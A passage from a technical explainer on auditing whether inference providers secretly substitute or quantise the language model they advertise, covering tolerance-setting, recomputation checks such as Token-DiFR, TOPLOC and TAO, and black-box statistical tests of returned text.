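The provider can divert more requests without exceeding the tolerance when the substitute is closer to the claimed model. In the yes-or-no example, the substitute is 0.05 from the reference, so a tolerance of 0.02 lets the provider divert 40 per cent of requests. If the substitute is itself within the tolerance, the provider can divert every request. This may be harmless if the distance captures everything the customer cares about, but a distance measured on one-word answers rarely does.

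The formula assumes that the provider diverts requests at random. A provider that recognises the verifier's prompts can answer those with the claimed model and divert as many others as it likes. It can also divert only easy requests, on which the two models give similar answers. The distance on the diverted requests is then small, so the allowance is large.

It also assumes that the provider otherwise matches the reference exactly. If a permitted setting already puts its honest answers at distance $h$ from the reference, the test is certain to accept only up to

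$$r = \frac{\varepsilon_1 - h}{d - h}$$

For $h = 0.01$, this reduces the guaranteed allowance in the example from 5 to about 2.6 per cent. But the honest deviation can also help the provider. If a setting lowers the share of "yes" answers to 49 per cent, a provider can send half of its requests to the substitute, which answers "yes" 55 per cent of the time, before the overall share reaches 52 per cent.

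The assumption that the test must accept every distribution within the tolerance weakens the bound most. A verifier can instead accept only the kinds of deviation that honest providers cause. A different temperature or system prompt tends to change all the answers slightly, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that the claimed model would rarely give. Two services can therefore be equally far from the reference and still look different in a list of their answers.

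Suppose the substitute uses a certain phrase in 40 per cent of its answers and the claimed model uses it in one answer per million. If the provider diverts 5 per cent of requests, the phrase appears in 2 per cent of all answers. An audit of 150 answers then has a 95 per cent chance of finding the phrase at least once, compared with about one in 7,000 if the provider is honest. This test catches the 5 per cent diversion that the formula allows, but it is less tolerant, because it will also flag an honest provider whose system prompt happens to encourage the phrase.

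Zhang and colleagues call such answers tells and give the general rule. If a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells and honest answers practically never are, the number of requests needed to miss the substitution with a probability of at most $\delta$ is

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r\,q}$$

When diverted answers contain tells, halving the diverted fraction doubles the number of requests the verifier needs. Without tells, the verifier has to detect a small shift in an average, and halving the fraction quadruples the number of requests. In one analysis of commercial models, Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 64 requests for a diverted fraction of 5 per cent and 8 for 40 per cent, which fits the doubling rule. Their recommended audit still follows the quadrupling rule, because it allows for uncertainty about how often honest answers look like tells.

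When Zhang and colleagues paired 17 commercial models as claimed model and substitute, 54 of the 272 pairs gave too little separation to distinguish the substitute from the claimed model. Many of these pairs were close relatives, and the formula also gives such substitutes the largest allowance.

Even a test that counts odd answers needs a tolerance. *API-TAIL* first fits one temperature to the whole batch of answers, to account for shifts that affect them all, and then counts as odd the answers that still look very unlikely for the claimed model. For short answers from services offering Qwen3.8-27B, it rejects a service only if more than 7 of 200 answers are odd. A provider can therefore still divert some requests to a substitute, but how many depends on how often the substitute gives odd answers, not on its total variation distance from the claimed model.

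### Three ways to choose the threshold

A verifier can derive the threshold from mathematics, from measurements of honest providers, or from the harm that a difference would do.

The mathematical approach works for checks that recompute the model's arithmetic. Yao and colleagues calculate the largest error that rounding could cause in each of a model's operations. For a sum of $m$ terms, the worst case is about $(m-1)\,u$ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,096 terms with an average absolute value of 1, the result could be off by as much as 1.0. On hardware that follows the standard rounding rules, the error cannot exceed this bound, so the test raises no false alarms.

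The worst case requires all the rounding errors to have the same sign, but in practice most of them cancel. Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound, which holds with at least 99.93 per cent confidence and reduces the 1.0 in the example to about 0.06. Errors measured on real hardware were smaller still, and for language models the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

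To set those measured thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU. For every operation, they recorded how far the results differed between each pair of GPUs, took the largest value at each percentile, and multiplied it by 3 as a safety factor. Some safety factor is necessary because, for any one operation, a new honest run has about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the largest of 50 earlier ones, and a model has many operations.

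They then tested how much a dishonest provider could do within each tolerance. An optimiser tried to force a chosen wrong output by changing the model's intermediate results, keeping each change small enough to pass. The table shows how often it succeeded, with ranges covering five groups of targets, from outputs the model had nearly produced to outputs it had assigned a very low probability.

| Tolerance | BERT-large (a text classifier) | Qwen3-8B (a language model) |
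|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured percentiles × 3 | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds also produced no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Mathematical bounds are still useful as a first check, because secretly swapping or quantising the model usually causes errors far outside them. But they are a poor defence against someone who designs changes to fit inside them.

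A threshold set from honest runs depends on which runs are included. *API-TAIL* simulates audits of the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the 95th percentile of the number of odd answers in each, and uses the highest as the threshold. This limits false alarms to about 5 per cent for every configuration on the list, at the audit size used for calibration, but gives no guarantee for other configurations. Without the five configurations that penalise repeated words or phrases, the test would have flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9 per cent of audits on short answers, compared with 3.5 per cent when they were included. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits on short answers and 99 per cent on long ones. Whether those are false alarms depends on whether such a prompt counts as a legitimate configuration,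 which is not a statistical question.

Adding configurations makes the test fairer but either raises the threshold or leaves it unchanged. A higher threshold can make substitution much harder to detect. When the temperature was fitted another way, the threshold for long Qwen answers had to rise from 5 to 10 odd answers in 200 to cover the same configurations. The chance of catching a provider that diverted a tenth of its requests to the previous release then fell from 69 to 6 per cent.

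Richter and colleagues base the tolerance on a change that users already accept. In their test of toxicity, the strictest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings. For translation, they used the distance caused by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. These choices are easy to explain, but they are sound only if a substitute at the same distance does no more harm than the accepted change. A change in sampling might make answers more varied, while a substitute at the same distance might make them worse.

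Basing the threshold on harm avoids that assumption, and medical researchers have long done this. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients rating their back pain on a 100-millimetre line. They report feeling slightly better, instead of the same, once the rating changes by 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference counts as practically none. According to *Conditional equivalence testing*, regulators routinely treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the amounts that reach the body differ by less than 20 per cent. The same article warns that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too wide and rarely achievable if it is too narrow. In many fields, the interested parties do not agree on a margin.

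AI research has few such conventions. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points so that readers can apply their own standard.

A customer who knows what errors cost can calculate a tolerance. Suppose the claimed model gets 2 per cent of requests wrong and the substitute 6 per cent, each error costs 5 dollars to fix, and the customer can accept an average added loss of 1 cent per request. The customer can then tolerate an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the error rate. Sending a fraction $r$ of requests to the substitute raises the error rate by $4r$ points, so the customer can accept the substitute on up to 5 per cent of requests. But the verifier would have to grade about 31,000 answers to detect an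 increase of 0.2 points with 5 per cent false alarms and 80 per cent power.

A total variation tolerance sets a loose upper limit on this cost. The probability of any event, including a wrong answer, differs between two services by at most their total variation distance. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore limits the increase in the error rate to 2 percentage points, or 10 cents per request in this example. The actual loss could be a tenth of that or less. The average loss is also the wrong measure for a customer who fears one disastrous answer more than many small mistakes.

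| Basis of the threshold | Risk to honest providers | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mathematics | None, if the hardware follows the rounding rules | Changes designed to fit inside a very loose bound |
| Honest runs | High for any legitimate configuration missing from the sample | Substitutes that differ no more than honest providers do |
| The user's cost of error | High if ordinary serving differences exceed the margin | Differences too small to matter to that user, but perhaps not to others |

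In the two-limit test, the verifier can set $\varepsilon_1$ by measuring how far honest providers differ from the reference, since the test must accept them. It can set $\varepsilon_2$ from the harm to the user, since the test must reject differences that do too much harm. The gap between the limits determines how many answers the test needs. If honest providers differ from the reference by more than the user can accept, $\varepsilon_1$ is larger than $\varepsilon_2$ and no number of answers will help. Lu and colleagues' coding agents came close to this, since some permitted configurations changed the agents' behaviour more than altered weights did. When $\varepsilon_1$ is larger, the verifier has to reduce the honest differences, for example by having the provider declare its configuration, or find a measure on which they are smaller.

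## Checks that recompute the model's work

A verifier that has the model's weights can run the model again on the provider's own prompt and answer. Because both runs use the same text, this removes most of the randomness that an outside customer has to average away. An honest provider's run should then differ from the verifier's only by numerical noise, so the tolerance has to cover little else.

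### Checking the tokens

Karvonen and colleagues published a check of this kind, Token-DiFR, in November 2025. The name stands for "divergence from reference". The provider sends nothing beyond its ordinary answer, and the check has five steps:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. The provider then answers the prompt as usual.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores at every position, and often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the answer does.
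3. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers that the seed produces to the scores and finds the token with the highest total.
4. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from that highest total. The result is the margin, which is zero if both sides chose the same token.
5. It averages the margins over many tokens and rejects the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

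With $u$ for the scores, $g$ for the random numbers and $T$ for the temperature, the margin between the verifier's token $\hat t$ and the provider's token $t^*$ is

$$\delta = (u_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (u_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the totals were 1.3 for "the" and 0.9 for "all", so a provider that returned "all" would get a margin of 0.4. Margins that large are rare in honest runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, 99.9 per cent of honest tokens had margins of 0.15 or less. If the totals had been 1.300 and 1.299, the margin would be 0.001, which rounding could easily explain. A count of mismatched tokens would treat both cases the same.

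Sampling settings often discard all but the likeliest tokens before the random draw. If the provider returns a token that the verifier's settings would have discarded, the margin is infinite. The test caps the margin so that one such token cannot determine the result.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran each model in nine configurations, each producing roughly a million tokens from 2,000 prompts. The reference configuration used the serving program vLLM in 16-bit arithmetic on one H200 GPU. Four honest variants used the older A100 GPU, split the model across four GPUs of either type, or replaced vLLM with HuggingFace's software. Four faulty variants used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the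 model doesn't have to recompute them, and using 8 bits saves memory.

The researchers report detection as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 300 tokens, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights was above 0.999 even on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. But an ordinary AUC also includes thresholds that would flag many honest providers. The next table gives stricter scores for the same model, using only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of up to 1 per cent.

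| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

On the usual scaling of this score, 0.98 means the test catches about 95 per cent of the 4-bit batches, and 0.79 means it catches a little under 60 per cent. So 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, are enough to detect 4-bit weights fairly reliably, but detecting an 8-bit cache takes thousands. On the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault almost perfectly.

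The test needs so many tokens because a compressed model usually gives the same answer as the original. The 4-bit copies chose the verifier's token at 92 to 93 per cent of positions, and a match contributes no evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 4-bit copy's margin averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.21, while honest margins averaged almost zero. For a single token, the difference is about a fifth of the standard deviation. If the tokens are independent, averaging over 300 of them reduces the standard deviation to about 0.012, less than a third of the difference.

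### Several honest set-ups under one threshold

The temperature error in the last column escaped because the threshold had to accept several honest set-ups. When provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, Token-DiFR detected the same error on the same model with a few thousand tokens. The margins for Qwen3-30B-A3B show what pooling changed:

| What the provider runs | Tokens that match | Average margin | 99th percentile of margins |
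|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set-up (vLLM, one H200) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest, model split over four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Honest, HuggingFace software | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 |

An honest provider with an A100 differs more from the reference than a provider with an H200 and the wrong temperature. A threshold high enough to accept the honest provider therefore also accepts the one with the wrong temperature. On the two smaller models, every honest set-up matched at about 99 per cent of positions, so pooling the set-ups weakened the test almost not at all. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the larger model was noisier because of its expert layers or because of how current software runs it.

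The HuggingFace run used the right weights at the right precision, and Karvonen and colleagues had copied vLLM's sampling procedure into it, but its margins were still at least as large as those of the 8-bit cache. They judged this deviation too large to be noise and left the run out of the default pool for this model. When they put it back, the 8-bit cache became hard to detect. The test's success in detecting 8-bit caches on this model therefore depends on a decision about which software counts as legitimate, which they made after seeing the measurements. They acknowledge that it is up to the user whether such a difference is acceptable. An honest provider that used HuggingFace's software for this model could fail the default test.

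The HuggingFace run looks worse than the 4-bit copy in the table's averages, yet the test detected 4-bit weights with that run in the pool. The discarded tokens probably explain this, since the averages leave them out but the test counts each one at the maximum margin. They made up 1.1 per cent of the 4-bit copy's output and 0.2 per cent of the HuggingFace run's.

Other statistics can detect some faults that the average margin misses. In one simulated bug, the software ignored the model's scores for 1 per cent of tokens and picked at random between the two likeliest. The average margin did not reveal this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled set-ups, but a statistic that kept only the largest margins separated the batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are under the verifier's model, revealed the temperature error. It needs no shared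 seed, but takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect faults such as quantisation. Its performance also fell to near chance against a simulated provider that deliberately matched the expected average, whereas Token-DiFR still worked. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such statistics in parallel. Each one adds a chance of a false alarm, so the individual thresholds must be stricter.

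They also suggest a shortcut for verifiers who cannot collect runs from many honest set-ups. The verifier makes a small deliberate change to one reference set-up, such as switching to an 8-bit cache, and uses the resulting deviation as the tolerance. However, a provider that secretly makes the same change will pass by definition.

### Fingerprints of the activations

When two runs compute differently, their activations usually differ a little, even if both choose the same token. Sending every activation would take too much data, because the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B alone produces 4,096 numbers per token. Providers can instead send a short summary called a fingerprint.

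In Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' second method, both parties use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which has only a few rows. The provider multiplies its activations $a$ by the matrix and sends the result. The verifier does the same with its own activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance

$$d = \lVert P a - P \hat a \rVert$$

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so activations that are far apart normally have fingerprints that are far apart too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to separate 4-bit weights from honest runs perfectly, and 16 were enough to detect an 8-bit cache almost every time. Even a short answer contains that many tokens, so the verifier can judge each answer by itself. Token-DiFR needs thousands of tokens to detect subtle faults and gives one verdict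 on the whole batch.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a fingerprint made from the largest activations. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, which can cancel to exactly zero in one run and not in another. A computer stores each number as a mantissa, which holds the leading digits, and an exponent, which sets the size. In 2,000 honest runs, the exponents matched for 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5 per cent of all 4,096.

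TOPLOC records the positions and values of those 128 activations once every 32 tokens. Storing these pairs directly would take 6 bytes each, or 768 bytes in all. TOPLOC instead fits a polynomial through all 128 points and stores its 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each. With one extra number needed to read the polynomial, the total is 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes its own largest activations and uses the polynomial to recover the provider's values. For 16-bit models, it accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 exponents differ and, among the rest, the mantissas differ by at most 10 units on average and 8 at the median.

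Ong and colleagues report that these limits accepted every honest run across different GPUs, GPU counts and attention software, and caught every change of model, prompt or precision they tried. But Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. The two groups may have tested different changes of precision. Ong and colleagues set limits for 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while Karvonen and colleagues used 4-bit weights and 8-bit caches.

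The problem seems to be TOPLOC's threshold, not its fingerprint. When Karvonen and colleagues fitted a separate detector to TOPLOC's measurements for each model, it also caught 4-bit weights within a few tokens. A limit of 38 mismatched exponents in 128 has to cover the worst honest case on the noisiest model, so it allows many more mismatches than a less noisy model needs. With separate detectors, TOPLOC's main disadvantage was that it needed more data. To detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, with an A100 checked against an H200, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

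Like any check on activations, a valid fingerprint shows only that someone ran the claimed model over the text, not that the model generated it. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Activation-DiFR stayed at 0.51 on the strict score, about the same as guessing, when the provider used the wrong seed or temperature. They argue that a dishonest provider would gain nothing, because it would have to run the correct model anyway to produce valid fingerprints. This probably overstates the deterrent, because by their figures running a model over a finished text is three to five times as efficient as generating it, so a provider with a cheap enough substitute might still save money. For critical uses, they recommend combining fingerprints with Token-DiFR, which also checks the sampling.

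### A tolerance for every operation

Token-DiFR and the fingerprints apply a tolerance near the end of the computation. Yao and colleagues argue for tolerating noise, and their system, TAO, applies a tolerance to every operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. The models they tested contained 1,000 to 5,000 operations each.

A worst-case limit on the error of a whole network would be too wide to be useful, because the possible error grows with every layer. TAO avoids this by checking each operation from agreed inputs. The actual differences between GPUs hardly grew along the network, so the tolerances don't need to be looser towards the end. The differences were typically between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth, with isolated spikes.

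Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, together with the tolerances. A provider then runs the model and posts a hash of the input and output. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands. Anyone who has reruns the model and finds a difference beyond the measured tolerance can open a dispute, which proceeds as follows:

1. The provider divides the computation into consecutive pieces and commits to the numbers that pass between them.
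2. The challenger recomputes the pieces and names the first one whose output is out of tolerance. By doing so, it accepts everything before that piece.
3. They divide the named piece in the same way and continue until a single operation remains.
4. The challenger compares the provider's result for that operation with the theoretical rounding bound. If the result is outside the bound, the provider has to prove otherwise or lose.
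5. If the result is inside the bound, a committee reruns the operation and votes by the tighter measured thresholds.

Splitting the operations in two each round would narrow 4,096 down to one in 12 rounds, and the tested models took 11 to 13. With 12 or more pieces per round, a dispute over the text classifier BERT-large took about three rounds. The challenger's computation during a dispute was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one ordinary run. When nobody objects, the provider's overhead is small. The required software settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 per cent, and the provider pays a low, fixed fee to post the hash on the Ethereum blockchain, where the prototype keeps its records.

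The last two steps differ in whom the parties have to trust. Anyone can check the theoretical bound, but it is loose enough that some of the forced wrong outputs described earlier passed it. None passed the measured thresholds, but applying them requires a committee with an honest majority.

Because disputes are possible, most results never need checking. The provider puts down a deposit and loses an amount $S$ of it if found guilty. Cheating with a cheaper model does not pay if

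$$S > \frac{C - C'}{d - \varepsilon}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the honest computation, $C'$ is the cost of the cheaper one, $d$ is the probability that a cheat loses the deposit and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that an honest provider does. Suppose the honest run costs 1 cent, the substitute costs 0.4 cents and the system catches a cheat 5 per cent of the time. If no honest provider is ever punished, the penalty has to exceed 12 cents. If 1 per cent are, it has to exceed 15 cents. A loose tolerance lowers $d$ and a strict one raises $\varepsilon$, so both errors increase the deposit that honest providers have to put down.

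TAO's results come from 32-bit arithmetic, but providers commonly serve language models in 16 bits. A single rounding error in BF16, a 16-bit format, can be about 65,000 times as large, so the tolerances would have to grow accordingly. A new GPU or software version can also push an honest provider's results past the published thresholds, so someone has to measure the new differences and update the thresholds. Even a difference within the tolerance can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Yao and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on a rule for such ties.

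They also expect model swaps and undeclared quantisation to fall far outside even the theoretical bounds. This is plausible, but their attack experiments altered intermediate results inside the claimed model, so the experiments don't measure how often the check catches swaps.

### Faults as small as a rounding difference

Even a tight tolerance accepts faults the same size as the differences it allows. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, measured this for INT8, a common format in which both weights and activations are 8-bit integers. The integer arithmetic is exact, as in Karim's method. The kernel then multiplies the total by two scale factors, which convert it back to the model's ordinary number range, and rounds the result to BF16. Two correct kernels can therefore disagree only in this output stage.

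Chen had previously designed seven checks for deciding whether two kernels were interchangeable, but had tried them only on kernels presumed to be good. To test whether the checks could detect a bad one, Chen inserted nine kinds of change into a reference version of the calculation. Five were plausible programming errors in the output stage, such as rounding once too often or cutting off digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Three were larger faults outside that stage, and one was a control that changed nothing. Chen ran 8,232 test cases across 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with different severities and two kinds of scale factor.

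The checks caught the larger faults every time and never flagged the control. But they never detected four of the five output-stage errors, which accounted for 4,704 cases. Many of those cases had no changed output to detect. For three of the four errors, at least one output changed in only 1,092 of 3,528 cases. Each output that did change moved to the neighbouring BF16 value.

Correct kernels can also differ by one step, so a tolerance below one step would reject some of them. The neighbouring BF16 values in the earlier example were 1 and 1.0078. If the exact result is very close to their midpoint, two correct kernels that apply the scale factors in a different order may return 1 and 1.0078. If the exact result is 1.0070, a correct kernel rounds it up to 1.0078, while a faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits returns 1. The verifier compares the same two numbers in both cases, so no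 limit on their difference can accept the first pair and reject the second.

A statistic that keeps the direction of differences might still catch the digit-cutting error, which always moves results towards zero. Legal differences would probably go both ways and partly cancel. Chen's tolerance check used only the size of the largest difference. The errors were also confined to single layers, so the study does not show how often they would change an answer.

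Chen proposes making every scale factor a power of two, which removes the need for a tolerance. Multiplying by such a factor changes only a number's exponent and causes no rounding, except with extremely large or small values. The order of the two multiplications then makes no difference, and the only rounding is the final one. Two correct kernels must therefore agree to the last bit, so the verifier can require equality. The digit-cutting error failed this check in all 494 cases in which it changed an output. Errors in the precision or order of the scaling no longer affect the result.

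The experiment used two kernels, CUTLASS and Triton, which vLLM treats as interchangeable. The table compares them on the models with their original scale factors, and on the same models after Chen requantised them with power-of-two factors. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so an increase means a loss of quality.

| Model | Layers that agree exactly, original factors | Layers that agree exactly, power-of-two factors | Prompts with identical answers, before and after | Change in perplexity |
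|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8, then 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8, then 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| Qwen3-14B | Not measured | Not measured | 0 of 8, then 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

The fall for the 8-billion-weight model is probably chance, and the uncertainty intervals for the other two reach 0.71 and 0.76 per cent. Only the smallest model was timed. Its prompt reading ranged from 9.6 per cent slower to 1.4 per cent faster, and its writing speed changed by less than 2 per cent. Chen's earlier study found a 157 per cent increase in perplexity, but almost all of it came from changing the scale factors without recomputing the weights to match.

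These figures come from one pair of kernels, one family of models and one type of GPU. This limits the evidence for the remedy more than the evidence for undetected errors, since a few examples are enough to prove that a one-step tolerance can miss real faults. Chen has withdrawn the earlier claim that the seven checks can decide whether two kernels are interchangeable. The rescaled model is also a derivative with different stored weights so, as with Karim's integer version, the parties first have to agree that it counts as the model the customer ordered.

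### Which substitutes fail, and who can run the checks

A verifier with the weights and a shared seed can expect to catch a 4-bit copy within a few hundred tokens. An unrelated model should fail sooner, because it normally differs more from the claimed model than a compressed copy does. Copies with 8-bit weights take a few thousand tokens to catch, and smaller deviations may also require matching hardware. A copy edited to change one answer is harder for Token-DiFR to catch, because its scores on other prompts may differ from the original's by less than the noise between honest runs. TAO would have a better chance, because the edited layer's deviation would probably exceed TAO's much tighter tolerance on many other inputs.

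Partial substitution is also easier to hide in an average. Suppose a provider uses the reference set-up for Qwen3-30B-A3B but sends a share $r$ of its requests to a 4-bit copy. Based on the table of margins, its average would be about $0.05r$. An honest provider with an A100 averages 0.02, so a threshold that accepts the honest provider also accepts the substituting one up to a share of about 40 per cent. Counting the discarded tokens would lower that percentage. Fingerprints reduce the problem because the verifier can judge each audited answer separately, and an answer from the 4-bit copy then stands out unless the provider also ran the correct model over it.

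The checks differ in how much the provider has to cooperate:

| Check | What the verifier needs besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Token-DiFR with a shared seed | The provider's sampling procedure and control over the seed |
| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Nothing from the provider except the answers |
| Activation fingerprints | Serving software that the provider has modified to record and send them |
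| TAO | Published tolerances, the provider's participation in disputes and, for some verdicts, a committee |
| Equality with power-of-two factors | Layer outputs from both kernels on the same inputs, and consent to the rescaled model |

At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, so the seed does not matter and any customer can check a service whose model is public. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services offering Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's answers were about as close to the 16-bit reference as its advertised configuration implied, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so the scores do not show that either substituted the model.

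A dishonest provider could also pass this audit by serving the right model only at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the shared seed, and providers would have to let customers set the seed and disclose how their software uses it. Some providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch how a verifier could replay this process if the provider recorded how each token was chosen, but they have not tested the method.

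All five checks require someone to rerun the model. If the model is closed, the developer can do this or give an auditor or regulator access to do it. A customer without the weights has only the returned text and any probabilities the service reports.

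## Tests that see only the returned text

A customer of an ordinary API sends a prompt and gets only text back. If the model is open, the customer can run a copy, but without the provider's seed and settings they cannot work out which token should have come next. They can only judge whether a batch of answers looks like the claimed model's output. Early tests of this kind assumed that an honest provider uses the same settings as the verifier. Two preprints from late 2026 drop that assumption because real providers often use different ones.

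### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a provider and to a reference copy, and collect several answers to each prompt from both. If both run the same model, two answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as two answers from the same source do. To measure resemblance they use a kernel, a function that takes two texts and returns their similarity. Their kernel counts the positions at which the two answers have the same token. The distance between the samples is

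$$D = \bar k_{RR} + \bar k_{PP} - 2\,\bar k_{RP}$$

where $\bar k_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar k_{PP}$ between two provider answers, and $\bar k_{RP}$ between one of each. Take four invented answers to one prompt, and treat each word as a token:

| Source | Answer |
|---|---|
| Reference | the old town hall burned |
| Reference | the old town gate burned |
| Provider | the new town hall closed |
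| Provider | the new town gate closed |

The two reference answers agree at four positions, and so do the two provider answers. A reference answer and a provider answer agree at two or three positions, with an average of 2.5. The distance is therefore 4 + 4 − 2 × 2.5 = 3.

A permutation test shows whether a distance of 3 is unusually large. The verifier mixes the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance. If the source makes no difference, the real grouping should give a distance typical of the random groupings. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which give distances of 3, 0 and −3. The real grouping gives the largest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show a difference. Hundreds of answers give enough groupings to recognise a value that would rarely occur by chance.

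A stricter kernel could count only identical answers as matches. With enough data, a test using this kernel would detect any difference between two models. But long answers are almost never identical, so a small sample would contain no matches.

Gao and colleagues simulated audits of five Llama and Mistral models. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against altered copies of the models. The alterations included 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). The test was much less able to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer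 code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

Commercial services usually return text rather than tokens, so the verifier has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. The test still detected every complete swap among 13 models, except between members of the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3.1-8B from the 70-billion-weight version in 75 per cent of trials.

### Why "different" does not mean "substituted"

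In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They accepted a service if it matched Meta's published weights at either 32 or 16 bits. Eleven services matched neither version, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. The most expensive audit cost less than a dollar per set of prompts.

Rejection means only that the answers follow a different distribution. The provider may have quantised or fine-tuned the model, but it may also have added a watermark or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3-8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. A swapped model could explain that distance, but the printed examples suggest a lower temperature than the customer requested, which would make the answers less varied without any change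 to the weights. Asked to continue a paragraph about a book, Perplexity's service named the same publisher and year three times, while the reference gave more varied answers.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that the string comparison rejected a Mistral service run by HuggingFace in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21 per cent.

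The size of the distance is also only a rough guide to harm. For services answering programming questions, it accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Passing doesn't prove that a service runs a model at full precision. Together AI had disclosed that it quantised models, yet all its services passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers declare this and say that no audited company learned of the work before publication.

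### One answer to each prompt

A provider can easily notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times and use the genuine model to answer them. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations.

For each of 100 prompts, the verifier gets one answer from the provider and generates 100 answers with its own copy of the reference model. It scores each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. The verifier then records where the provider's score ranks among all 101.

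If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should land in each tenth of the order. If 20 land in the highest tenth, the provider's wording is unusual for the claimed model more often than it should be. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how far the places depart from an even spread.

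Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the string comparison, giving each 100 requests to the provider. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantised copy from none to all, and averaged the power over that range:

| Model | Copy served | Rank test | String comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
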